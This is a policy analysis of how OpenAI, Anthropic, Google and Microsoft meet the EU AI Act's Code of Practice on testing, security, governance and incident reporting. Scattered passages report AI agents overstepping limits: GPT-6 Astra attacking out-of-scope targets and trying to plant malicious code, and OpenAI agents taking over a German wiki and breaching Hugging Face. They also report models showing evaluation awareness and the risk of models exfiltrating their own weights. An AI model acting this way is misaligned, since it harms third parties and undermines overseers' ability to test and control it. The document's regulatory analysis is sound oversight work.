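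OpenAI's treatment of cyberattacks in the Astra card is closer to what the Code describes. The company sets out three catastrophic scenarios: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. For each, it assesses whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, money or effort an attacker needs. This is recognisably risk modelling, but OpenAI does not publish a probability for any of the scenarios. The card's account of safeguards summarises a longer internal report, so OpenAI may have made estimates it did not publish.

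Microsoft considers severity and likelihood when it models a risk, and uses the results to choose which scenarios to test. When it rates a model, it also takes some account of outside factors, such as how much help people can already get from existing tools. However, Microsoft does not explain in its framework how much likelihood affects the decision to release a model.

Anthropic describes its uncertainty in words. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, it judged that the model had not reached its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards in place. This account is more informative than a simple pass, but it concerns the model's capability, not the probability of an attack. Anthropic has separately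 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low, and METR reviewed that rating in October 2026.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) suggests that measurable tiers are easier to write than probabilities. In its sample cyber tier, a model is dangerous if it can succeed half the time on problems that take a median human expert eight hours. The biological tier covers help from a model that could lead to more than 100 deaths. METR presumes that a model has reached this tier if it scores about as well as earlier models for which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took precautions. A company could test whether a model has reached either tier, but neither tier estimates how likely an attack is. METR offers both as examples that developers can replace.

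The main public change is that some companies now say they estimate the probability and severity of risks. According to Campos, no company published such estimates before the Code, and OpenAI still did not include them in its account of Astra's biological and cyber risks. Only the companies and the AI Office can read the Model Reports that would show whether useful estimates exist.

### When outsiders must test a model

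With two exceptions, Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires qualified independent external evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests.

The Code has an exemption for models "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference can be a model from before the Code, or a newer one that has passed the full assessment and whose Model Report the AI Office has received. The company must compare the two models on benchmarks of both general ability and abilities specific to the risk, though it can disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The exemption also requires that the company foresee no materially different way the new model could cause the harm.

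The exemption is probably most useful for the cheaper models that companies release after a flagship. Anthropic reasoned similarly in July 2026, when it concluded that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical and biological risk than Mythos 5 and applied the same protections as for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. This does not show that Anthropic used the exemption, and the UK's AI Security Institute still tested Opus 5 on cyberattacks. If a reference model later proves not safe enough to serve as one, the company has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

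The other exception is for a company that looks for evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint anyone qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. In both cases the company must justify the exception in its Model Report, so it cannot skip outside testing just because the launch date is close.

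Outside evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and adequate information security. They must also be financially and operationally independent of the developer. The Code does not ban developers from paying them, but a firm that gets most of its income from one developer might not qualify.

Under the Code, evaluators should have adequate access to the model, which can include its written reasoning (its "chain of thought"), its internal activations, and a version with as few safeguards as possible. They should also have relevant information, computing power and enough time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. This is not a fixed minimum, but a company that allows only a few days should have a good reason.

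Under the Code, a company must publish its criteria for choosing the evaluators who get free access after release, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. For tests before release, the Code tells companies to let evaluators keep control over publication within the limits of confidentiality agreements, which can be considerable. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its August 2025 report on GPT-5 because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR had not given a company that right over any other report on its website.

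### What companies promise about outside testing

The companies' public documents are less definite than the Code. OpenAI writes in its compliance document that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which can include independent evaluators when a model approaches or reaches a new tier. The Code makes outside testing the default, whether or not a model is close to a new tier. OpenAI's document is a summary covering several laws, so its full Framework may contain a firmer commitment, but readers could not use the public document to hold OpenAI to the Code's rule.

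At Microsoft, internal experts who are independent of the team developing the model decide when to involve outsiders. Their independence protects the decision from some commercial pressure, but the Code does not leave that decision to the company. Microsoft says outside involvement sometimes means reviewing tests that Microsoft ran. A review can catch mistakes, but it does not meet the Code's requirement that outsiders conduct evaluations.

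Microsoft's initial screening raises a similar problem. It uses general benchmarks, and only models that show frontier capabilities go on to a deeper assessment. The Code also requires benchmarks specific to the risk before it exempts a model from outside testing. Microsoft intends to move towards more direct tests as methods mature. Until then, unless Microsoft runs further tests that it does not describe, its public procedure seems to let some models skip the deeper assessment on weaker evidence than the Code requires.

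Google's *Frontier Safety Framework 3.1* commits the company to involving external parties "where required or appropriate", the same wording as in *Frontier Safety Framework 3* of September 2025. This wording is compatible with the Code, and "required" could cover the Code's rule without naming it, but outsiders can't predict from it which of Google's models external parties will test.

### Outside testing of six releases

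For each of three companies, the table compares a leading model released before August 2025 with a later one. Google's later model is Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, so the Google comparison covers a shorter period than the other two.

| Model | Outside testing | Time and access | Published estimate of probability or severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 (April 2025) | METR, on autonomy and AI research | Unclear | None |
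| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan and four unnamed firms | Three days for Apollo, two of them with visible reasoning; "limited" time for the UK institute; a version trained not to refuse for SecureBio; feedback on blocking decisions for the four firms | None for biological or cyber risks |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Apollo Research, on deception and misalignment | Unclear | None |
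| Anthropic Claude Mythos 5 (2026) | METR, on AI research | Unclear | Verbal judgements about capability |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | No outside tester mentioned at release | Unclear | None at release |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Outside testers, whom Google did not name | Unclear | Unclear |

The entries for o3 and Claude Opus 4 come from the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They may leave out some testers, so the number of names in each row does not measure how much outside testing grew.

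Outsiders tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before the Code. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute first evaluated frontier systems in November 2023. The Code could still have changed how many risks outsiders test for, or the terms on which they test.

Google's disclosure has improved from a low starting point. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card in apparent violation* (2025) reported that when Google released the model without a card, it told reporters it had run internal "development" and "assurance" evaluations. Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) in April, which said that a report on dangerous capabilities would follow. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google published a separate safety report in the month of release. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Google had not named the outside testers, so nobody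 could check its account with them.

The Astra card is the best evidence of how outside testing works under the Code, and the results are mixed. SecureBio had good access, testing a version trained not to refuse requests, with OpenAI's production filters switched off, and, separately, versions with safeguards. Irregular, a security company, ran 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, and Astra solved 86. OpenAI also published unflattering findings. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the scope of its task, for instance by trying to get malicious code into open-source software.

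Apollo had three days to look for strategic deception and sabotage, far less than the 20 business days the Code suggests. Astra's responses indicated awareness of being tested in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. The UK institute could not complete its tests of whether monitoring would catch Astra misbehaving during longer tasks. Both organisations were working on loss of control, a risk the Code requires developers to assess.

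OpenAI may still have kept its commitment, because the suggested period is an example, evaluators can reuse tests they have already built, and the card omits how long the UK institute had. But the rule is meant to produce independent evidence before a release decision, and one of the evaluators said it had learned little about this risk.

A short schedule can also leave safeguards unchecked, as an earlier release shows. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK institute could not properly verify whether the final version of its safeguards worked. OpenAI relied on other outside red-teamers and said they had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. The Code requires companies to test safeguards more thoroughly the more a release decision depends on them,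 so testing an earlier version leaves an important gap.

Coverage of the compulsory risks is also uneven. None of the outside tests that OpenAI describes for Astra concerns harmful manipulation. OpenAI also uses biological tests to represent chemical risks, reasoning that biological threats could be more severe. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) found that Anthropic had run no internal or external chemical evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after the AI Act's duties began. The Code's compulsory risks include those from chemical weapons, though companies may have good reasons to concentrate on biology.

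Six releases are too few to establish a trend, and the later models are more capable, so companies would probably have tested them more thoroughly even without the Code. The comparison does not support strong claims, such as that the Code created outside testing or that 20 business days have become normal. It also cannot show that companies make no risk estimates, because they may put them only in their Model Reports. Those reports must describe the access and resources that each outside evaluator received, so the AI Office can ask OpenAI why Apollo had three days.

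## Security and responsibility inside the company

A thief who copied a model's weights could run the model without the filters or monitoring its developer had tested. The Code's sixth commitment covers this danger, and its eighth covers who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk. Outsiders rarely see either kind of work, so most of the evidence is what companies write about themselves.

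### The attackers a company must plan for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires every signatory to define a Security Goal stating which attackers its security should stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers the company should expect, given what its models can do now and may soon be able to do.

The glossary describes the non-state outsiders as comparable to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with major hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company. Insiders include disgruntled employees, senior managers and industrial spies who have taken jobs at the company. They also include AI models, because a model might copy its own weights out of the company's systems.

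The Code does not mention state-backed hackers by name. Each company decides whether to expect attacks from them, and the AI Office then reviews that decision. A company with one of the world's most capable models would struggle to argue that it does not expect any.

An appendix pairs each security objective with a specific measure. It covers ordinary office security, such as multi-factor login and software updates, and four other areas, which the table compares with OpenAI's public description of its security in its May 2026 Frontier Governance Framework.

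| Area | Measures in the Code | OpenAI's description |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased weights | A register of every device that holds a copy; alerts if someone copies them to an unmanaged device; 256-bit encryption; inspections of data centres | Encryption; continuous monitoring; approval by more than one person; detailed logs; inspections |
| Interfaces with access to the weights | Access only for people and software that need it, checked at least every six months; security reviews of the software; limits on output | Authorised staff only; regular reviews of access; rate limits; monitoring |
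| Insiders | Background checks; training; sandboxes around models; checks for tampering with training data | Screening; training; monitoring for unusual activity; sandboxes with restricted outbound connections |
| Assurance | Red-teaming; bug bounties; integrity tests of staff; outside reviews if the company lacks expertise | Red-teaming; penetration tests; outside audits and certification; vulnerability disclosure programmes |

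A company can replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the substitute in its Model Report. It can also phase measures in as its models become more capable. The company must also explain in the Model Report how its measures meet the Security Goal and how far they match outside guidance, such as a report by RAND, a US research organisation, on securing model weights.

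### Security promises before and after the Code

OpenAI's published promises have changed the most in form. The Future of Life Institute found only illustrative examples of security controls in OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework. The new document describes controls that OpenAI says it uses, under headings that closely follow the Code's appendix.

OpenAI does not name any attackers in the new document. It says it aims to protect its critical assets from unauthorised access, disclosure or compromise, which could mean stopping a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. OpenAI calls its list of controls non-exhaustive, and the Code requires the Security Goal only in the Model Report, so it may have given the AI Office a more specific answer. OpenAI also does not say in the public document which controls are new or whether it has spent more on them.

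Anthropic was further along in July 2025. Its ASL-3 Security Standard already listed which attackers were in scope and which were not, which was something close to the Security Goal the Code would require. Anthropic had applied the standard since May, when *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reported that the company was limiting outbound traffic to make the weights harder to steal. Anthropic wrote that it adopted the stronger protections before establishing that they were necessary, partly to start refining them. It made this upgrade seven weeks before the Code was final and cited its own policy as the reason.

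The Code's commitments on insiders go further than what Anthropic had promised after the May 2025 change to its security standard, which Campos described. In its statement on signing the Code, Anthropic presented that change as having "clarified which actors are in-scope".

Anthropic's later compliance framework covers the protection of model weights, but Anthropic does not specify in either the announcement or the July 2026 summary which attackers the framework is meant to stop. In the summary, Anthropic writes that it protects its models with two-party controls, access checks for each user and multi-factor authentication. It lists these measures under the G7's voluntary code of conduct, but that is weak evidence about their origin because the page is organised around voluntary commitments.

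Google DeepMind ties its thresholds to the RAND report's security levels. The Future of Life Institute notes that Google does not specify the measures for each level because it expects them to "evolve substantially". RAND defines its levels by the attackers they should withstand, so Google also had a partial Security Goal. Since April 2026, Google has recommended higher levels, which is a stricter commitment on paper but does not show which controls are in place.

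Google's policy goes further than the Code's explicit minimum for the most dangerous models, mentioning security up to the fourth of RAND's five levels, which concerns state-backed hackers. The Code goes further for less dangerous models. All three companies' 2025 policies applied the strongest security once a model reached a threshold, or once the company could no longer rule that out, while the Code requires a Security Goal and appropriate measures for every systemic-risk model unless a more capable one is available for anyone to download. As downloadable models improve, that exemption covers more of a company's older and cheaper models.

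### Dividing up responsibility for risk

Commitment 8 separates four responsibilities that a fast-growing company might otherwise leave to the same few people. Suppose a head of product wants to release a new model. Under the arrangement that the Code presumes to be sufficient, they would work like this:

- The head of product owns the risk, because that executive's work creates it. Owning it includes managing the response to a serious incident.
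- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the process and carries out risk assessments. This executive must not also run research or product development.
- An internal audit team, with outside help where appropriate, gives assurance that the process works.
- A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees all of this.

The separation is meant to prevent the person with the most to gain from a launch from being the only judge of its dangers. The board must also ensure that those responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Companies can choose a different structure, and smaller ones can use a simpler version.

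The leading companies had parts of this structure in 2025. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was responsible for making sure the company designed and carried out its safety policy properly. That role resembles support and monitoring, but the officer also shared release decisions with the chief executive. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could only advise the company's leadership. At Google DeepMind, an internal council periodically reviewed how the company was implementing its framework. Assurance had the fewest precedents.

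The law firm Latham & Watkins warned in its September 2025 briefing, *EU AI Act*, that the Code's guidelines for compliance and audit structures might conflict with how companies already assigned responsibility.

On 28 October 2026, the EU's Publications Office published the European Commission report on how to interpret the commitment. The report focuses on the division of responsibilities, which it identifies as the part most in need of clarification. It interprets the text based on its wording, context and purpose, and applies two general principles of EU law, that duties should be proportionate and that rules should have practical effect. It uses this analysis and a comparison with other industries to derive priorities for each measure and a checklist.

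An emphasis on purpose and practical effect would make it hard for a company to justify a chief risk officer who has the title but no information or influence. But the report came out 15 months after the Code and almost three months after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, so it cannot have shaped the arrangements that companies had published by the summer of 2026. Those companies had to work out for themselves what the commitment required.

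### OpenAI Ireland and its equivalents

OpenAI has made the most visible change. Its May 2026 document names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider of its systemic-risk models in the EU and makes that company responsible for complying with the Code. The Irish company's board exercises "systemic risk oversight" for EU purposes. A US company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, is responsible for complying with SB 53.

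This gives the Irish directors a formal duty that the Preparedness Framework did not. OpenAI will present the document's material updates to them and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It also gives the AI Office a company in the EU to hold responsible, although Article 54 of the AI Act would have required a provider based elsewhere to appoint a representative there anyway.

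OpenAI probably moved little authority to Dublin. Its public document names the Irish board as a new overseer but describes no new power over models. OpenAI does not say that the board can stop a release, see test results before one, or overrule executives in San Francisco. The Preparedness Framework still governs release decisions and gives the board no part in them. The board may have such powers under unpublished internal rules.

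The document is also an incomplete account of Commitment 8. It assigns oversight to a specific board but does not say which executives own the risks, who monitors them or who provides assurance, beyond mentioning legal and compliance reviews. It gives no figures for staff, budgets or computing power. OpenAI does promise to draw up and carry out a plan to correct any failure to follow the Code that it finds in its yearly assessment of the document. This promise could have more effect than the Irish board's new title.

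Anthropic also has an Irish company, Anthropic Ireland, Limited. In a report under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, Anthropic states that this company provides Claude.ai in the EU. The report concerns a consumer service under a different law and does not show that the Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk.

Anthropic made a more substantial change under its voluntary policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which receives the company's Risk Reports every three to six months, can now request outside reviews of them. The trust's members have no financial interest in the company, which gives the trust some independence from management. This arrangement is closer to assurance in the Code's sense than anything in OpenAI's document. Anthropic did not cite the Code as a reason for the change.

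Google's and Microsoft's documents provide less evidence of the Code's influence. Google's new passage on governance may only describe authority that its internal councils already had in 2025. At Microsoft, the staff who decide when to involve outside experts are independent, which fits the Code's idea of separating monitoring from development, but their independence matters most when they can also delay a release.

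### Protection for staff who raise concerns

Employees are often the only people who can tell whether a company follows its written procedures. The Code asks signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture" and gives examples of what would indicate one:

- anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do it;
- staff use the internal channels, and the company acts on their reports;
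- the company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year;
- it does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

These are only examples, so a signatory that never runs such a survey has not automatically broken the Code. Existing whistleblower law applies separately.

By the time the Code came out, Anthropic and OpenAI had comparable arrangements. Anthropic let staff anonymously report breaches of its safety policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer or the board, and it prohibited non-disparagement clauses that could discourage them from speaking up. OpenAI's policy was to track and investigate each report, and its employees could read summaries of the Safety Advisory Group's test results and recommendations, within confidentiality limits. The Future of Life Institute found nothing comparable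 in Google DeepMind's framework, though the company may have such rules elsewhere.

In July 2026 Anthropic described three channels: an emergency alert system, a forum for general concerns, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of its commitments under the Responsible Scaling Policy. The description of the anonymous channel does not mention the separate compliance framework. An employee who thought the company had neglected manipulation, which only the compliance framework covers, might be unsure whether to report it through this channel. Anthropic could easily improve the channel by explicitly extending it to the company's legal commitments.

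The AI Office made the larger change when it opened the whistleblower channel the Code's chairs had asked for. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI*, it had been unclear until then whether insiders at the companies with the most powerful models could safely report concerns to the Office.

The Office launched its whistleblower tool at the end of November 2025 (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox through which the Office can ask follow-up questions without learning who the person is.

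This lets staff reach a regulator through a channel their employer does not control. But it is not strictly an effect of the Code, because staff at developers that did not sign can use it too.

The EU's Whistleblowing Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act only since August 2026. It prohibits retaliation against employees, contractors and suppliers who report through the appropriate channels, but the Future of Life Institute cautions that some member states may be slow to implement the extension. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* warned that people who reported breaches before that date risked retaliation from their employers, though Karl Koch, the founder of an AI whistleblower organisation, thought that existing EU rules on reporting product-safety problems might protect some of them.

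Many people who build these models work in the United States. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, argues that the tool is useful to them too, because insiders anywhere can now ask experts anonymously whether a concern is serious. Koch notes that US regulators similarly accept tips from abroad, although they can do little to protect the people who send them. An engineer in San Francisco who used the tool would have to rely mainly on anonymity and American law for protection, including SB 53's whistleblower rules.

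## What companies must now tell the AI Office

Before the AI Act's obligations took effect in August 2025, companies mostly decided for themselves what to tell governments about their models. Signatories must now give the AI Office a fixed set of documents, each with its own deadline.

### From the first notice to the launch

Article 52 of the Act, rather than the Code, requires the first notice a company sends. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of knowing that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so this notice can arrive before the model exists.

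Under the Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the company must approve its Framework within four weeks of the notice and at least two weeks before launch. It must deliver the Model Report by launch.

The Model Report can be up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. In that case, the company must send a shorter interim report without delay, including its reasons for going ahead. In this example, the Office might not see the detailed test results until 22 October, three weeks after people started using the model.

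The Office does not approve models before launch, so the company can release one without waiting for an answer to its report. If the report arrives on launch day, the Office has no time to object first. It can still ask questions and use its enforcement powers afterwards.

### What a Model Report contains

The Code's list of contents is long. A signatory must provide:

- a description of the model's architecture, abilities, training method and data, the versions it offers, and how people use the model, including to develop or monitor other models;
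- a specification of how it intends the model to behave, including the topics on which the model should refuse instructions and the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation starts);
- its justification for considering the risks acceptable, the conditions under which that justification would fail, and an account of how it made the decision;
- its risk models and estimates, and all test results relevant to understanding the risks, with the methods, scoring, comparisons with human performance where applicable, and random samples of the model's answers;
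- its safeguards and their limitations, its Security Goal, and its security measures;
- available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, within the limits of confidentiality agreements, and its reasons for choosing the evaluators;
- a high-level account of how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, and how later models may differ;
- any information about the model that could change how risks need to be managed, such as a more efficient architecture or written reasoning that humans find harder to follow.

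OpenAI and Anthropic already published some of this in their system cards. Those cards contained much less about the last two items, because a system card mostly describes a finished model. From these two items, a regulator could learn about a new danger before the model that poses it is ready. Companies would be unlikely to publish this information voluntarily, because they have strong commercial reasons to keep it from competitors.

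A signatory must update the report if it has reason to believe the report's justification no longer holds. A serious incident or near miss can be such a reason, even if it involved a similar model rather than the one in the report. If the signatory deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

A company can skip the six-monthly update for one of its most capable models if that model has not changed since the last report, or if the company will release a more capable one within a month. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so a leading developer may often have to send the Office a report on a new model within six months anyway. The updates probably matter more for a model that stays in use longer while the company gives it new tools or more computing power.

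### When a company must report an incident

The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm:

| Harm to which the model directly or indirectly led | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights by a person or by the model itself | 5 days |
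| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The period for reporting begins when the company knows, or thinks it reasonably likely, that its model was involved. In the first report, the company gives the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of the model's involvement, what the company has done or plans to do in response, and what it recommends the authorities do.

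Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. Within 60 days of resolving it, the company must submit a final report that includes a root cause analysis. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*).

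Article 3 of the Act defines a serious incident by the other harms in the table, so the five-day category for cybersecurity breaches is an addition. It is important because the best-known incidents of 2026 were AI agents hacking other organisations, which would be hard to fit under the other headings unless the damage was severe.

The first of two remaining gaps concerns cases where a model does something nobody intended without causing measurable harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that none of the deadlines clearly applies to such a case. The Code calls an incident that could have become serious a near miss. It expects companies to use information about near misses when they assess risk, but sets no separate deadline for reporting them.

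The second gap concerns unreleased models. According to The Next Web, the duties in Article 55 begin when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

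The Code is broader on this point because signatories promise to report incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act. If a court decided that the Act does not cover unreleased models, this part of the Code would be a voluntary promise like earlier ones.

### What governments received before

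The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested some models before release. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* describes the company's collaboration with both as part of its support for shared safety research and outside testing. These arrangements were voluntary, so a company could choose which models to share and for how long.

The institutes got access to the models themselves, so their staff can try to break a model's safeguards. The Code does not automatically give the AI Office that access, and the Office instead reads a description of how well the safeguards held. The Commission has also sought access by agreement. Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to its newest model, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage. Since August 2026 the Office has had the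 power to demand access.

Incident reporting had less precedent than testing. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the EU had adopted rules requiring it for general-purpose AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had agreed to warn one another through the Frontier Model Forum about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) noted that it was unclear how they used the agreement. Four months after the Code came out, the institute also found no public OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents.

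On paper, the Code gives a regulator much more information than any government routinely received before. Signatories must report on every systemic-risk model without waiting for a request, even if they consider the model safe.

### What stays confidential

Very little of this has to become public:

| Information | What the AI Office gets | What the company must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | The full text | A summary, if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks |
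| Model Report | The full text, except for anything that national security law requires the company to remove | A summary of the results and safeguards, on the same condition |
| Incident reports | First report, updates and final report | Nothing |
| Detailed architecture, full documentation of tests, records of key decisions | Available on request | Nothing |

Companies can remove commercially sensitive information from the summaries, along with details that would help someone get around their safeguards. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that is no riskier than an accepted reference model.

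Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A full account of how testers got a model to help with a pathogen would help someone trying to make one, and companies will report their mistakes more frankly if competitors cannot read the reports. But because of the secrecy, outsiders cannot tell whether a Model Report is careful or superficial.

### What the AI Office has asked since August 2026

Mätzler dates the AI Office's first formal requests for information to 24 August 2026. That is more plausible than the 29 August date given in some reports, because Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August.

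Virkkunen confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, but did not name them. The Commission had not written to every provider, she explained, because it had been in close contact with some of them for months. She described four subjects:

- how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model;
- how much access they give outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
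- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules.

A signatory's Model Report should already cover its security and the access it gives evaluators. The Office may have been writing to companies that had not signed, or may have found that some reports lacked detail. It may also have wanted answers with more legal weight. Euractiv explains that if a company ignores a first request, the Commission can send a second and fine the company if it still does not reply.

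Incident reports soon became a bigger issue. OpenAI had told the Office about the Hugging Face breach. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that it had also received a report about a German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over in the spring, but spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not say when OpenAI had sent it. Reuters reported, according to The Next Web, that OpenAI's leadership knew about the takeover weeks before the company disclosed it publicly. Outsiders cannot tell whether the report was late because they don't know when OpenAI filed it or under which category of harm.

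Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, says that OpenAI did not report the wiki incident, but the Commission's own confirmation that it did is probably more reliable. The article mainly covers a third case, in which outside researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted the software registry RubyGems in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

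OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit a security flaw. If that is correct, there may have been nothing to report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. The law's wording allows that. The Code's deadlines are of little use until somebody settles which events count as serious incidents.

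That same week, OpenAI announced a new internal framework for reporting cases of misalignment faster. Since 2025, the Code had required signatories to have a process for tracking serious incidents. Either OpenAI's existing process was too slow, or the company wanted to include misbehaviour that the Code does not clearly cover. The announcement came after weeks of bad publicity, which is enough to explain its timing.

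In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office sent them because it found the documents the companies had shared voluntarily insufficient.

The Commission was still asking questions in November. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an article by the journalist Maximilian Henning, who reported that the Commission had requested additional information from the two companies. It wanted to know:

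- how many incidents there had been;
- where they had affected the EU;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response;
- whether new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor, as some reports suggested.

Later coverage mentions only the October requests, so the November questions may have been a follow-up to them and not a separate formal step.

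The last question concerns less legible reasoning, which the Code gives as an example of what a Model Report should mention. The Commission may have wanted more detail than the reports contained, or it may have been asking about models that the companies had not reported on because they had not released them. The question about changed practices also shows that the Commission was following up on the incident reports.

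Formal proceedings may follow. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had not published the replies or announced an evaluation of either company's models.

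Any proceedings would have to address the Act's research exemption. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts had questioned in October whether the Act covers such research.

### Whether the AI Office can check what it receives

The requests have mostly produced more statements from the companies, and critics doubt that the Office can verify them. In an open letter to EU leaders, three organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) argued that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. Two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including Stuart Russell, joined them. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, they asked the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, for instance about computing power and test results. They also asked the Commission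 to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where needed.

This objection is stronger for some declarations than for others. Claims about outside testing are fairly easy to check, because the Office can ask the evaluators. The Code allows evaluators to send details of their access and resources directly to the Office when the company submits its Model Report.

Test results are harder to verify. The Office can request more samples of a model's answers or repeat a test on the released model. But a model can have a dangerous ability and still score low if the company did not try hard enough to bring it out, and finding that out takes skilled staff and access to a version with few safeguards. Security is even harder to verify, because the Office can learn little from a written description of encryption and access controls about whether they would stop a determined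 thief.

The objection is strongest for incidents. Companies cannot report incidents they fail to notice, and unless someone else reports them, the Office will not know to ask. Outside researchers discovered both the German wiki and the RubyGems case, and there may have been other incidents that nobody found.

The Office's small staff makes all of this worse. In the statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the Code's chairs contrasted the Office with the UK's AI Security Institute, which had recruited experts from the leading companies by approaching them directly, hiring quickly and paying far more than government usually does. They thought the Commission's recruitment rules would send such people elsewhere. They also complained that nobody at the Office was responsible for following developments in frontier AI. That may have improved, since Uuk reports that the Office briefed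 an advisory body in November 2026 on new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research.

The Commission says it has the powers it needs and is using them. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Regnier as saying on 11 September that the Act "is fully enforced" and that the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. He also told the companies to get their advanced models under control. According to Mätzler, the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and opened channels for complaints and for reports from businesses that build on the models. These channels and the whistleblower tool give the Office some information that does not come from the developer.

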